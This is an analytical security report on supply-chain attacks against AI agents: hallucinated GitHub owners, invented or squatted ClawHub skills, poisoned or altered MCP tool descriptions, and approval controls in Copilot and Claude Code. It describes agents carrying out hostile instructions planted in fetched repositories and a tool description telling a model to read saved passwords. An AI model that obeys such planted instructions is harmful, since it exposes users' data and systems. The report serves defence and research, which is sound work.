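The name `requests` is enough for pip to install that package. A GitHub slug also includes the repository's owner, and any number of owners can have a repository with the same name. People tend to remember only the project's name. For example, the slug for LibrePods, a popular project that supports Apple's AirPods on other companies' devices, is `kavishdevar/librepods`. If a user tells an agent to "clone librepods" (copy the repository to the user's computer), the model has to supply `kavishdevar`.

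Suppose the model writes `librepods/librepods` instead. If GitHub has no account called `librepods`, the command fails. An attacker can register that account, create a repository with the expected name and wait for the next request. The user is unlikely to notice, because the repository name they asked for is correct.

Cloning a repository does not run its code, but the agent usually reads some of the files afterwards, and hostile text in them can steer what the agent does next. A skill is even riskier because the agent loads it to follow its instructions.

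### How often models get the owner wrong

*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, which calls this attack HalluSquatting, tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by asking them to print a command for cloning each of 15 repositories. It repeated each request 100 times. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's trending page. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018 and were among the best known on the site.

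The models named the wrong owner in 92.4 per cent of answers about the recent repositories and in 0.9 per cent of answers about the old ones. (The study's abstract gives "up to 85%", which does not match its results.) The models gave correct owners only for repositories created before their training data ended. Popularity offers little protection, because a project often becomes popular before any model has learned who owns it.

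An attacker could exploit a smaller share of the answers. About 27 per cent of the answers on recent repositories named an owner account that nobody had registered. Many of the others named a real account unconnected to the project, which an outsider could not take over. Models often repeated the repository's name as the owner, so a project's developers can remove one likely target by registering that account themselves.

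The study did not cover repositories that are neither trending nor famous. An old but obscure project might do as badly as a new one.

### Agents that search and agents that do not

Those answers came from memory. Coding agents can search the web, but Google's Gemini CLI did so in only about 15 per cent of 500 requests to clone the recent repositories. It gave the right slug in 11 per cent of the requests, an owner name that nobody had registered in 26 per cent and somebody else's repository in 21 per cent. The rest produced no usable command.

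Cursor's command-line agent did much better with four of the six models, searching in 59 to 99 per cent of runs and getting 1.5 to 8 per cent of the slugs wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it searched in only 31 per cent of runs, and it got the slug wrong in exactly the runs where it did not search.

The wording of the request also affected how often the models searched, and users can't be expected to know which phrasing makes their agent search. When the user wrote "clone" and the repository's name, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99 per cent of runs and Sonnet in 21 per cent. When the user asked for a command to clone the same repositories, Gemini searched in 2 per cent and Sonnet in 49 per cent.

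Across all the wording tests, the slug was right in 93.4 per cent of runs with a search and 0.9 per cent of runs without one. If $s$ is the share of runs in which the agent searches, the share of wrong slugs is:

$$\text{wrong} = 0.066 \times s + 0.991 \times (1 - s)$$

The agents searched in 68 per cent of these runs, so the formula gives an error rate of 36 per cent. If the agent program had forced a search every time, the rate would have been about 7 per cent, assuming that searching worked equally well in the runs where the agents skipped it. The agents chose when to search, so this is not a controlled experiment, but differences between the requests are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

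Searching does not help much when several projects share a name. In one test with `antigravity-manager`, Gemini searched in every run and still chose the wrong repository in 55 per cent of them.

### From a wrong name to a working attack

The researchers registered the account `librepods`, created a repository there and asked six coding agents to clone LibrePods, with 20 runs per test. They recorded how often each agent fetched their repository and how often it then carried out instructions they had planted in the files. They ran similar tests on three personal assistants that install skills, with ten runs each.

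| Agent | Fetched the researchers' resource | Attack succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 20–35% |
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 20–25% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| OpenClaw | 8 to 10 of 10 | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The ranges cover different planted instructions and, for OpenClaw, different models. The lowest OpenClaw result came from a GPT-5.4 model that inspected the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

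The middle column matters more than the last for anyone building an approved list, because checking the slug would stop the attack before the agent fetched anything.

The samples are small. With 20 runs, a success rate of 20 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 44 per cent, and ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate of about 70 per cent. All the coding results come from one repository that the researchers chose as a case study. For skills, they tested installation with harmless copies and tested the hostile instructions separately on their own machine, so the overall figures combine two experiments. Because they published only harmless material, they did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught a real attack. The agents were versions from early 2026, and newer ones may search more often.

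### Skills requested by name

OpenClaw and the two related assistants get their skills from ClawHub, a public registry that listed more than 56,000 skills when the researchers tested it. Each skill has a display name for people and a slug for software, and the two can differ. For example, the skill shown as "DuckDuckGo Web Search" has the slug `ddg-web-search`, so a user who copies the display name from ClawHub's page has not given the agent the slug. In ten requests for this skill, OpenClaw produced the slug `duckduckgo-web-search` every time, which no skill was using.

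Agents also dropped words from skill names. `skill-vetter` was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. The researchers asked OpenClaw to "install skill vetter" 40 times, using four models. It chose `vetter`, which did not exist, 38 times and a different skill, `skill-vetter-v2`, twice. The researchers suspect the cause is ClawHub's installation guide, which the agent reads before each install. The guide uses the word "skill" so often that models may treat it as filler.

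In a wider test, the researchers requested 14 skills ten times each from OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of these 140 requests, 127 led to a slug that nobody had registered and 13 to the right skill. Eight of the 13 correct results were for one skill, `setup-automatik`. These figures don't give an error rate for ClawHub as a whole, because the researchers chose seven of the skills for having a word in their names that agents might drop, and the other seven for having a display name that differed from the slug. They ran every trial by hand, so there are only ten per skill.

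### Skills that the model makes up

Users also describe what they need and ask the agent to recommend a skill. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 prompts of this kind to 12 configurations (four models on their own and eight agents). They took 5,000 from developer forum questions. They built the other 10,000 from descriptions of popular skills, so a correct answer always existed. They counted a name as invented only if it appeared in neither the registries they searched nor the skill files on GitHub.

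Every configuration invented names, at rates from 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0 per cent for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, running the small model Ministral-3 8B. The average rate was 43.1 per cent for the forum questions and 29.4 per cent for the prompts built from descriptions. Many forum questions had no suitable skill, so the only correct answer was to name none.

These much higher rates are not directly comparable with the 4 or 5 per cent for packages, because Yuan and colleagues calculated the invented share of distinct names, counting each name once however often it appeared. If a model recommends one real skill 99 times and one invented skill once, its rate is 1 per cent by mentions and 50 per cent by distinct names. The rates also leave out prompts for which a system named no skill. Claude Code's rate was 34.6 per cent, but it named no skill for 90.9 per cent of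 prompts and invented only 81 distinct names in the whole test.

The study's totals are also hard to reconcile. It reports 5,669 distinct invented names, 92.8 per cent of which came from only one configuration each. Yet its counts for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338, which would mean that each name came from more than three configurations on average. The rates may therefore be based on a looser count than the 5,669 figure. The finding that every system invents skills probably holds, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

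Some of the names describe an ability, such as `file-system-operations`. Others borrow the name of a familiar product, such as `visual-studio-code`. Of the 5,669 names, 851 match a package on PyPI or npm. Models also paraphrase real names. When Yuan and colleagues described a skill called `monitoring-cpu-usage`, one model suggested `cpu-performance-monitor`.

An ordinary typosquatting filter would flag only 9.3 per cent of these invented names, because the median name was six single-character edits from the nearest real skill.

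### Defences tested on skill names

Yuan and colleagues asked seven models whether particular skills existed. The models rejected about 91 per cent of the names they had invented but accepted only 10 per cent of the real skills. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two figures, was 51 per cent, and random guessing would score 50. Most of the models finished training before Anthropic published the skills standard in December 2025, so their training data would have included few real skills. Most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested were much better at recognising package names.

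Retrieval worked much better. Each prompt listed the ten real skills with the closest descriptions and told the model to recommend only from those. Yuan and colleagues tested this on four open models with 2,000 prompts.

| Defence | Invented share of distinct names | Prompts with no skill named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 73.9% |
| Asking the model to remove names it cannot verify | 33.2% | 87.4% |
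| Retrieval | 3.2% | 68.0% |
| Both | 2.7% | 79.4% |

Even with retrieval, the models usually failed to name the right skill. When a correct answer existed, the best of the four named it 16.0 per cent of the time with retrieval, down from 20.7 per cent without it. The two weakest models improved, in one case from 2.2 to 15.4 per cent. The measure accepts only the skill whose description the researchers used, so a suitable alternative would count as a mistake. SkillsMP, the largest registry they searched, lists more than 1.7 million skills, many of which presumably do similar jobs.

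Another defence accepts a name only if two configurations produce it independently. Yuan and colleagues report that this removed 92.8 per cent of invented names but kept only 44.8 per cent of real ones. The first figure is the share of invented names that came from only one configuration, so it describes data they had already collected, not a new test. The rule also accepts invented names that several models share, which are the most valuable ones for an attacker to register.

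### Why search helps with one problem and not the other

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* recommends that agents search before they fetch anything, but Yuan and colleagues found high rates of invented names even in systems that could search and were told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate with search was 49.4 per cent.

The studies used web search for different tasks. A search for "librepods" leads to the project's page, whose address includes the owner. A search for `file-system-operations` returns many pages about file systems, but they don't show whether a registry has a skill by that name. Yuan and colleagues say that web search "runs the wrong check". The right check is to query the registry for that exact slug.

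Their results do not show whether searching affects the rate of invented skills, because they did not run the same model with and without search. The only configuration without search, Claude Opus 4.7, had a rate of 36.7 per cent, lower than Sonnet's. But Opus is a different model, and its training data was recent enough to cover the skills standard.

A search can also lead to a malicious copy of a repository. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026), a developer describes searching for one of their own projects. Google returned the original, but Bing returned somebody else's repository with the same name, description and history, plus a recently added link to a file. GitHub removed the copy about six weeks after the developer reported it. The developer then wrote a script that found about 10,000 repositories following a similar pattern.

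In July 2026, the security company Island described a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories. According to Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026), more than 800 posed as skills or tool servers, and those appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. An agent that checked whether a project existed, or whether several sites listed it, could have accepted one of these malicious projects.

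### Who may publish under a name

Registries can prevent some of these attacks by controlling who uses which names. But GitHub told the HalluSquatting researchers in February 2026 that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and poses no security risk to the site. The researchers suggest requiring repository names to be unique across GitHub, which would be hard to introduce because forks normally keep the original repository's name.

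ClawHub checks that a publisher has the right to use an owner's name, but does not check who the publisher is. Yuan and colleagues report that it accepts week-old accounts. SkillsMP collects skill files from public GitHub repositories, so nobody has to submit them.

In June 2026, unrelated accounts were found to have published 23 plugins under ClawHub's own unprotected prefixes, such as `@openclaw/` and `@clawhub/`, according to OffSeq's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief, says there was no evidence of malicious code and that ClawHub had removed all 23 by 19 June. OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains that ClawHub now rejects a plugin if its prefix does not match the publishing account.

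Owners of a project or brand can also ask ClawHub's staff to intervene. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the evidence staff accept, such as control of the matching GitHub organisation, web domain or npm prefix. Staff may then reserve the name, transfer it, hide the existing listing or add a redirect. This process helps when somebody else has taken the name of a real project or brand, but it does little for a name like `file-system-operations`, which has no rightful owner to make a claim.

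### Reserving the names that agents get wrong

A registry could reserve such names itself. In May 2026, ClawHub told the HalluSquatting researchers that it was considering reserving risky aliases, adding stricter checks on slugs that closely resemble existing ones, and making agents look up a skill's details before installing it. By August, staff could add an alias after a claim, and a renamed skill kept its old slug as a redirect. ClawHub's pages on publishing and on claims do not mention reserving names that models tend to invent.

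Aliases should work well when users ask for a real skill. A redirect from `vetter` to `skill-vetter` would have corrected 38 of the 40 failed requests in the HalluSquatting tests. ClawHub could find many such cases by comparing its display names with its slugs, without querying a model.

Reserving names is less effective for skills that the model has invented. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations, and the 500 most common invented names accounted for 57 per cent of the invented recommendations. That figure probably overstates what a registry would achieve by reserving those names, because the researchers took them from the same prompts they used to measure coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name for a prompt in 7.8 of ten runs on average, while the open models did so in only 1.5 to 2. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reservation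 cannot replace an exact registry lookup.

### Scanning skills for malware

ClawHub told the researchers that registering a wrong slug is not enough for an attack, because its automated checks block malicious releases. New releases may stay unavailable until those checks finish. Each audit ends in a label such as "Pass", "Warn" or "Malicious", though OpenClaw cautions that audits are not a guarantee.

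Malicious skills have reached the site anyway. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* cites research by the security company Koi that found 824 of them. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported more, including two that stole data from Macs. ClawScan, a public tool described on pkg.go.dev, has a setting that matches the scanners ClawHub uses. An organisation can use it to repeat the checks on its own copy of a skill, but an attacker can also run it before publishing.

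A skill can pass security scans and still contain malware. On 26 November 2026, the security company AIR described a campaign it named TrojanPony. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers had published "improved" copies of popular coding skills in 487 GitHub repositories. The copies worked as advertised but also installed a program that stole passwords. One was still listed on skills.sh, a skill directory run by the web company Vercel, with passing audits from three scanners. The scanners had checked only the written instructions, and the malware was in the accompanying program files.

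Five of the attackers' repositories had also reached GitHub's trending page, possibly helped by bought stars. An agent that treated popularity as a sign of safety would have been more likely to choose them.

Strict scanning has the opposite problem of raising too many false alarms. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran an NVIDIA scanner over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their agents load or could install. It raised 276 serious warnings. They read all of them, found no malware and judged 269 to be false alarms. Some of the flagged skills contained hostile phrases only to tell the agent to ignore them. The scanner also blocked nine of the ten malicious skills they wrote to test it, so it seems useful for choosing what a person should read.

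### What an approved entry needs

An approved list of repositories and skills can also map the user's words to a slug, which a package list rarely has to do. Each entry therefore needs the everyday name as well as the exact slug.

| Field | Repository | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| What the user may say | "librepods" | "skill vetter" |
| Slug | `kavishdevar/librepods` | `spclaudehome/skill-vetter` |
| Reviewed copy | The identifier of one commit | One version, with a hash of every file |

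A commit is a saved state of a repository. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifier serves the same purpose as a package's hash. As with packages, allow-listing a name alone does not protect against a stolen account. The TrojanPony attackers, for example, used a stolen token to add their malware to 20 genuine repositories belonging to one developer. A skill's hash must cover any bundled programs as well as the written instructions.

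The agent program can then handle a request in a fixed order:

1. It looks up the user's words in the approved list before the model suggests a slug.
2. If exactly one entry matches, it fetches the reviewed copy from that entry.
3. If several entries match, it shows the user the full slugs and asks which one they meant.
4. If nothing matches, it asks the user for the full address or searches the registry for candidates, and sends the result for review without fetching it.

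The program itself has to ensure that the agent searches before it fetches. The HalluSquatting study likewise recommends changing the fetch tool so that it cannot run until a search has run. For skills, Yuan and colleagues recommend refusing any name that does not lead to an actual skill file in a trusted index.

Giving a repository's full address takes the user a few seconds, and the agent then doesn't have to guess the owner. The user still has to take the address from the project's own site, since a search engine may return a copy.

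The program must also verify what it fetches. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not do this for plugins fixed to a reviewed commit. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the tools requested the right commit but never checked that the files they received matched it. An organisation that relies on reviewed commits should therefore compare the files with the approved copy before an agent loads them.

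## MCP servers and plugins

An approved list can control which tool server an agent connects to, but it cannot guarantee that the server still behaves as it did during the review. The operator of a remote server can change how it responds at any time, even between an agent's requests, whereas a downloaded package or skill stays the same until somebody downloads another copy. GitHub Copilot and Claude Code can both match servers by web address or launch command. Both can also match by display name, but their vendors warn that this is not a security control.

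### From connection to tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and the agent program connects to it as a client. Suppose a developer connects a coding agent to the server of an issue tracker:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs the tool accepts.
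3. The model reads this list and writes a call, such as `create_issue` with a title.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which does the work and returns a result for the model to read.

The last two steps may repeat hundreds of times a day.

Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine. The client starts them with a command, often `npx -y` followed by a package name, so an invented or squatted name is as dangerous as in any other package install, and the same checks work.

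A remote server runs on its operator's computers, and the client needs only its URL. The user's organisation never receives the code, so it has no file to hash. If a reviewer approves `https://mcp.example.com/` on Monday and the operator replaces the program behind it on Tuesday, the agent will use the new program without a new download or approval.

### Changed tool descriptions

The operator can just as easily change the tools' descriptions, which the model uses to decide when and how to use each tool. Suppose a reviewer approves a tool called `get_forecast`, which returns the weather for a city. A month later, the operator adds a sentence to its description telling the model to read the user's saved passwords and include them in every call. The tool's name and the server's URL have not changed, so a list that checks only those still allows it. Putting hostile instructions in a tool's description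 is called tool poisoning.

A client could detect the change by storing a fingerprint of each tool at the time of the review:

$$f = H(\text{name}, \text{description}, \text{input format})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. The client recalculates $f$ whenever it receives the list of tools, and blocks any tool whose value has changed until somebody reviews it again. Even a harmless correction to a description would trigger a review. The fingerprint doesn't cover behaviour, so a server could keep sending the approved description while returning false or hostile results. The allow-lists in Copilot and Claude Code have no rule for matching descriptions, so an organisation would need separate software to check the fingerprints.

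*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an 89-day study which found that registry descriptions of servers go out of date at uneven rates. According to that study, choosing servers for a new audit by how much they have drifted leaves too much uncovered, which is a reason to recheck every approved server on a schedule. *ProbeID* (2026) addresses how to verify a tool's identity when registry information has drifted.

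### How the MCP Registry verifies publishers

The open-source project behind MCP launched the official MCP Registry in September 2025 as a source that public and private catalogues could build on, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). In late November 2026 it was still in preview, with a warning that its data might be reset. Each entry gives a server's name, its location (a package name or a URL) and instructions for running it, but the registry doesn't hold any code.

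Every name starts with a namespace that the publisher must prove it controls. The publishing guide from Model Context Protocol describes three ways to do this:

- **GitHub:** A publisher who logs in as `alice` can use names that start with `io.github.alice/`. Names under an organisation's account now require the role of Owner, because ordinary members could otherwise overwrite the organisation's servers.
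- **DNS:** The owner of `example.com` generates a pair of keys, puts the public key in the domain's DNS records and signs the login with the private key. The registry checks the signature against the record and allows names that start with `com.example`.
- **HTTP:** The owner puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on the website instead.

This proof ties a server to an account or domain, but anyone can open a GitHub account or buy a domain. A stranger could register the account `alice-tools` and publish `io.github.alice-tools/weather` with a valid proof.

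The registry also checks whether the publisher controls the software the entry points to. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* explains that how well this check works depends on the kind of software.

| What the entry points to | What the registry checks |
|---|---|
| npm package | The package's own metadata contains the server's name |
| PyPI, NuGet or Cargo package | The package's README contains the server's name |
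| Docker image | A label on the image contains the server's name |
| MCPB bundle (a ready-built file on GitHub or GitLab) | The file's address contains "mcp", and the entry includes a hash, which the registry does not verify |
| Remote server | Nothing that connects the URL to the publisher |

The first three checks prevent a publisher from listing someone else's package as its own, because only the package's owner can add the server's name to it. They do not stop a squatter who controls both the package and the listing. For MCPB bundles, the client is supposed to verify the hash before installing, which detects an altered file but does not show who made it.

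Remote servers have the weakest check. A server named `com.example/weather` may have a URL on a different domain. Several publishers can list the same URL, so under Model Context Protocol guidance, catalogues should not treat a shared URL as evidence of ownership or endorsement. The registry once required a remote URL to match the namespace, but a Model Context Protocol code change shows that the project had removed that rule by November 2025.

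Two flaws disclosed in May 2026 weakened even the stronger checks. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), the registry skipped the label check on a Docker image if the image's host returned a "too many requests" error, so a publisher could list someone else's image. Version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone who controlled one copy of the registry reuse a victim's GitHub identity token on another copy and publish under the victim's namespace. An organisation that approved servers by namespace alone would have been exposed to both flaws.

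### What the registry leaves to others

Users of the MCP registry should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", according to its moderation policy. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and completely broken servers, but keep servers that are buggy or have known security vulnerabilities. The MCP terms of service also forbid listings that falsely imply a connection with another organisation, but the registry does not check for this automatically.

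The Model Context Protocol project leaves security scanning to package registries and to downstream catalogues, such as marketplaces that copy the official data and add ratings or reviews. It expects agent programs to use those catalogues instead of the official registry. Package registries don't hold the code of remote servers, so those servers go untested unless a downstream catalogue tests them. In 2025 Socket quoted Tadas Antanavicius, one of the official registry's leaders, as saying that source-code scanning and defences against tool poisoning would have to wait for later versions.

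Publishers cannot edit a version's entry after publishing it, according to Model Context Protocol. This is useful for packages because the entry keeps pointing to the same release. For a remote server, it fixes only the URL and the catalogue's description, and the program at that URL can still change.

When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry "deleted" but usually leave it available to catalogues. Model Context Protocol suggests that catalogues copy the data about once an hour. A malicious server could therefore stay in a catalogue for about an hour after its removal, or indefinitely if the catalogue never updates the status of old entries.

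*What a Random Draw* tested 400 server entries chosen at random from the registry and published each result. A random sample includes neglected servers that a list of popular ones would miss. The testing tool, `mcp-probe`, is public and checks whether a server follows the protocol and works reliably. An organisation could run it before approving a server, but a malicious server could pass.

### Allow-lists in Copilot and Claude Code

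Both products allow any server until an administrator restricts them. Their main controls are similar.

| Control | What it matches | If nobody sets it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's managed allow-list | URL, exact command or display name | Any server can run | Enterprise owners, who can let teams set their own |
| Claude Code's managed allow-list | URL, exact command or display name | Any server can run | Account owners or device administrators |
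| Claude Code's `managed-mcp.json` file | Nothing, because it supplies the servers itself | Users add their own servers | Device administrators |

None of these controls checks who published a server, so the MCP Registry's namespace verification doesn't directly affect what they allow.

Copilot's allow-list became generally available in August 2026, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). If the settings are malformed or Copilot can't verify them, it blocks the server. Administrators can keep the list as a file in one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. They should limit who can commit to that repository, since anyone who can may change the list.

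Claude Code combines an organisation's allow-list of MCP servers with each user's own list, so users can approve more servers unless an administrator also turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Anthropic describes `managed-mcp.json` as the way to take exclusive control. Users cannot add servers when that file is in place, and an empty file blocks nearly all servers.

Copilot also has an older "Registry only" policy, which limits developers to servers in a registry that their organisation has chosen. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that this policy checks only the server's name or ID, and that users can get around it by editing a configuration file. GitHub recommends the managed allow-list instead. VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* says the editor now gives the allow-list priority, so a server that is in the registry but not on the allow-list stays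 blocked.

VS Code can also run Claude and Codex sessions, but those agents ignore Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default wherever those settings apply. An administrator who allows Claude sessions again has to restrict their MCP servers through Claude Code's own settings. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* states that, in cloud sessions, Copilot's list does not cover servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. It suggests using the firewall to block the addresses those servers need.

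### Same name, different server

Suppose an organisation wants its agents to use two servers, GitHub's remote server at `https://api.githubcopilot.com/mcp/` and a local file tool started with the command `npx -y @acme/files-mcp@1.4.2`. An administrator could approve the display names `github` and `files`, or the URL pattern `https://api.githubcopilot.com/*` and the exact command.

| Display name | What it connects to or runs | List of names | List of URLs and commands |
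|---|---|---|---|
| `github` | `https://api.githubcopilot.com/mcp/` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `github` | `https://github-mcp.example.net/` | Allowed | Blocked |
| `files` | `npx -y @acme/files-mcp@1.4.2` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `files` | `npx -y acme-files-server` | Allowed | Blocked |
| `work-github` | `https://api.githubcopilot.com/mcp/` | Blocked | Allowed |

A user, or an agent acting for the user, chooses the display name when adding the server. If a user asks an agent to set up the file tool, the model might invent the package name `acme-files-server` and write it into the configuration under the display name `files`. If an attacker has registered that package, the list of display names allows it to run. The list can also block the right server, as it does here if a user names GitHub's server `work-github`.

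In both products, once a list contains any URL rule, every remote server has to match a URL rule, and a name is no longer enough. Command rules have the same effect on local servers. A list with URL rules and names but no command rules therefore checks remote servers by URL but still admits any local program with an approved name. That program could then connect to any remote server unless network rules prevent it.

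### What an approved command or URL leaves open

An exact command does not always start the same program. GitHub's example allow-list includes `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, which fetches the newest release of that package. As with a package entry, specifying an exact version mostly prevents this.

Environment variables can also change what a command does. Claude Code compares a server's command and arguments but ignores its environment variables. Anthropic notes that some variables change what Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, loads at startup. A server could therefore match `node server.js` and load extra code first. An administrator can avoid this by defining the whole server, including its variables, in `managed-mcp.json`.

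URL patterns with an asterisk in the hostname can be too broad, so writing out the full hostname is safer. In Claude Code, `https://mcp.example.com/*` covers only the standard HTTPS port, but a pattern with an asterisk in the hostname covers every port. If a hosting company gives each customer an address under its own domain, a pattern such as `https://*.hosting.example/*` would approve every customer's servers.

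### Plugins and their marketplaces

A plugin is a bundle that can add skills, tool servers, hooks and other extensions to an agent in one step. Users install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that anyone can publish, often as a file in a GitHub repository.

Both products let administrators restrict marketplaces with the `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting, which GitHub (2026) introduced for Copilot as a preview in June. Copilot identifies a marketplace by its source, such as a GitHub slug, a web address or an npm package. Setting the list also turns off Copilot's built-in marketplaces, and an empty list blocks all plugin installs. VS Code has a separate device policy for the same purpose. Anthropic also applies its version of the list, and a list of blocked marketplaces, in claude.ai.

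Matching by source matters because marketplace names are as easy to copy as server names. According to Anthropic, adding a marketplace to Claude Code replaces any existing one with the same name. If a team tells people to install `formatter@acme-tools`, and a user later adds a stranger's marketplace also called `acme-tools`, following the team's instruction could install the stranger's plugin. Anthropic reserves a few names for its own marketplaces, such as `claude-plugins-official`, but `acme-tools` is not reserved.

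Approving a marketplace is also much broader than approving a package, because it covers every plugin its owner lists now or later. Copilot's entries can specify a fixed commit of the repository, which freezes the catalogue but not necessarily the code of plugins it lists from other repositories. Copilot administrators can also require a marketplace's plugins to update automatically, which installs new code before anyone in the organisation has reviewed it.

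An organisation that wants to review each plugin can publish its own marketplace containing reviewed copies and allow only that one.

### Tool squatting and verified registries

Several researchers have proposed stronger registries for tools. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (2025) defines tool squatting as misrepresenting a tool so that agents use an attacker's tool instead of the one they need. It proposes a private registry in which an administrator must approve each tool and agent. Agents must log in before they can search for tools. The registry can sign each tool's description so that agents can detect changes to it, and an administrator can immediately cancel a compromised tool's registration and credentials.

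Under this design, agents search only the private registry, so an attacker gains nothing by putting a fake `invoice-lookup` tool on the open internet. The protection depends on the administrator, who could still approve a convincing fake. Like the fingerprint, a signature covers a tool's description but not its behaviour.

*SMCP* (2026) proposes a similar central registry with strict naming rules, a unique identifier for each tool, and limits on what a tool can access while it runs. The identifiers distinguish tools that share a name. As with packages, rules against lookalike names should help more with typosquatting than with invented names.

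*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP that separates the decision to admit a server from monitoring it afterwards, and describes how other systems can handle the monitoring. It draws on adversarial tests that gave models collections of 29 tools. The tests covered poisoned registries, tools whose inputs change while in use, and shadowing, in which one tool takes another's name. The separation makes sense for remote servers because an initial review can't cover later changes.

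### Calls to tools that do not exist

Models can invent tool names just as they invent package names. Suppose the issue tracker's server offers `create_issue` and `update_issue`, and the model tries to call `close_issue`. The client doesn't find that name in the list it received from the server, so it returns an error. The model can then use `update_issue` or tell the user that it cannot close the issue.

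Unlike `pip install`, a client with a fixed tool list never looks up names in a public registry. If `close_issue` isn't on the list, a call to it fails even if an attacker has registered that name in every public registry.

Constrained decoding could prevent the error, and a client may have only a few dozen tool names to enforce. But an error message is usually safer, because a forced substitution could be harmful here too. If the list contains `delete_issue` but not `delete_comment`, a model that starts to write `delete_comment` may be forced to write `delete_issue` and delete the whole issue.

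Invented tool names can cause harm if the list of tools can grow without approval. A connected server could add a tool called `close_issue` after the review, which is one reason to check for new tools as well as changed descriptions. An agent might also respond to the error by searching for a server that offers `close_issue` and connecting to it. Its call would then go to whoever had published a tool under the invented name, as in slopsquatting.

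### Central catalogues and open discovery

Some projects aim to make this kind of search easier. GitHub says its Agent Finder, which users can add to Copilot as a skill, implements an open specification called Agentic Resource Discovery. According to the registry group's charter, a separate MCP working group is developing Server Cards, a standard format for describing servers, with its own discovery mechanism.

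Open discovery can find servers that no central catalogue lists, and no single operator decides what to include. The official MCP Registry, for example, excludes servers on private networks. But with open discovery, each agent has to judge for itself whether a result is genuine, using descriptions that the publishers wrote. *ProbeID* cites research on ToolTweak, an attack that targets how agents select tools.

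A central catalogue gives everyone the same proof of who published a name, and one place to report and withdraw malicious entries. But a flaw in the official registry can spread to every catalogue that copies from it. The official registry also does little of the reviewing that people might expect from a central authority, and its working group has ruled out ranking servers or choosing between them for users.

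An organisation can let agents search freely for servers while restricting which ones they connect to. For example, under a managed allow-list, VS Code lets developers browse the whole registry but runs only approved servers. An agent could likewise search without restriction, then submit a server's full registry name, its URL or command, and its list of tools for review. Until a reviewer adds the server to the allow-list, the agent would work with the tools it already has.

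## Web addresses and domains

Web addresses are harder to check than package names. No single registry lists them all, domains can get new owners when their registrations lapse, and one site can host pages by millions of authors. Models also invent addresses, though the highest published rates come from prompts that researchers wrote to provoke mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict which addresses some of their tools open automatically, based on where the address came from or whether it was already public. These rules also guard against a separate danger, that opening an address can send a stranger the user's private data contained in it.

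### What an address identifies

In `https://docs.example.com/guide/install?lang=en`, the host is `docs.example.com`, the path is `/guide/install`, and the query is `lang=en`, which passes extra information to the site. The registrable domain is `example.com`, the part that somebody registers and pays for.

Each ending, such as `.com` or `.org`, has its own registry, which records the domains taken under that ending, such as `example.com`. The registry has no list of the hosts and pages under each domain, because the owner can add them without telling anyone. A program can look up a host in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into network addresses. To check whether a page exists, the program normally has to request it, which sends the full address to whoever runs the site.

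Owners have to renew their domains, often every year. If they stop paying, a stranger can register the domain and receive the traffic from old links. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) warns that model-written code can refer to invented or expired domains. If a web page loads a JavaScript library from such a domain, whoever registers that domain can run code in visitors' browsers.

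An agent cannot always tell from the domain who wrote a page, since anyone with an account can publish files on `github.com`. Like a remote tool server, a website can also change after a review, or serve an agent different content from what the reviewer saw.

### How often models invent addresses

For the June 2026 study *Phantom Squatting*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 asked two small commercial models for the web addresses of 913 global brands. The 685,339 prompts produced 2.1 million distinct URLs. The study classed 809,455 of these (37 per cent) as pointing to non-existent domains, and from them listed about 250,000 domains that anyone could still register.

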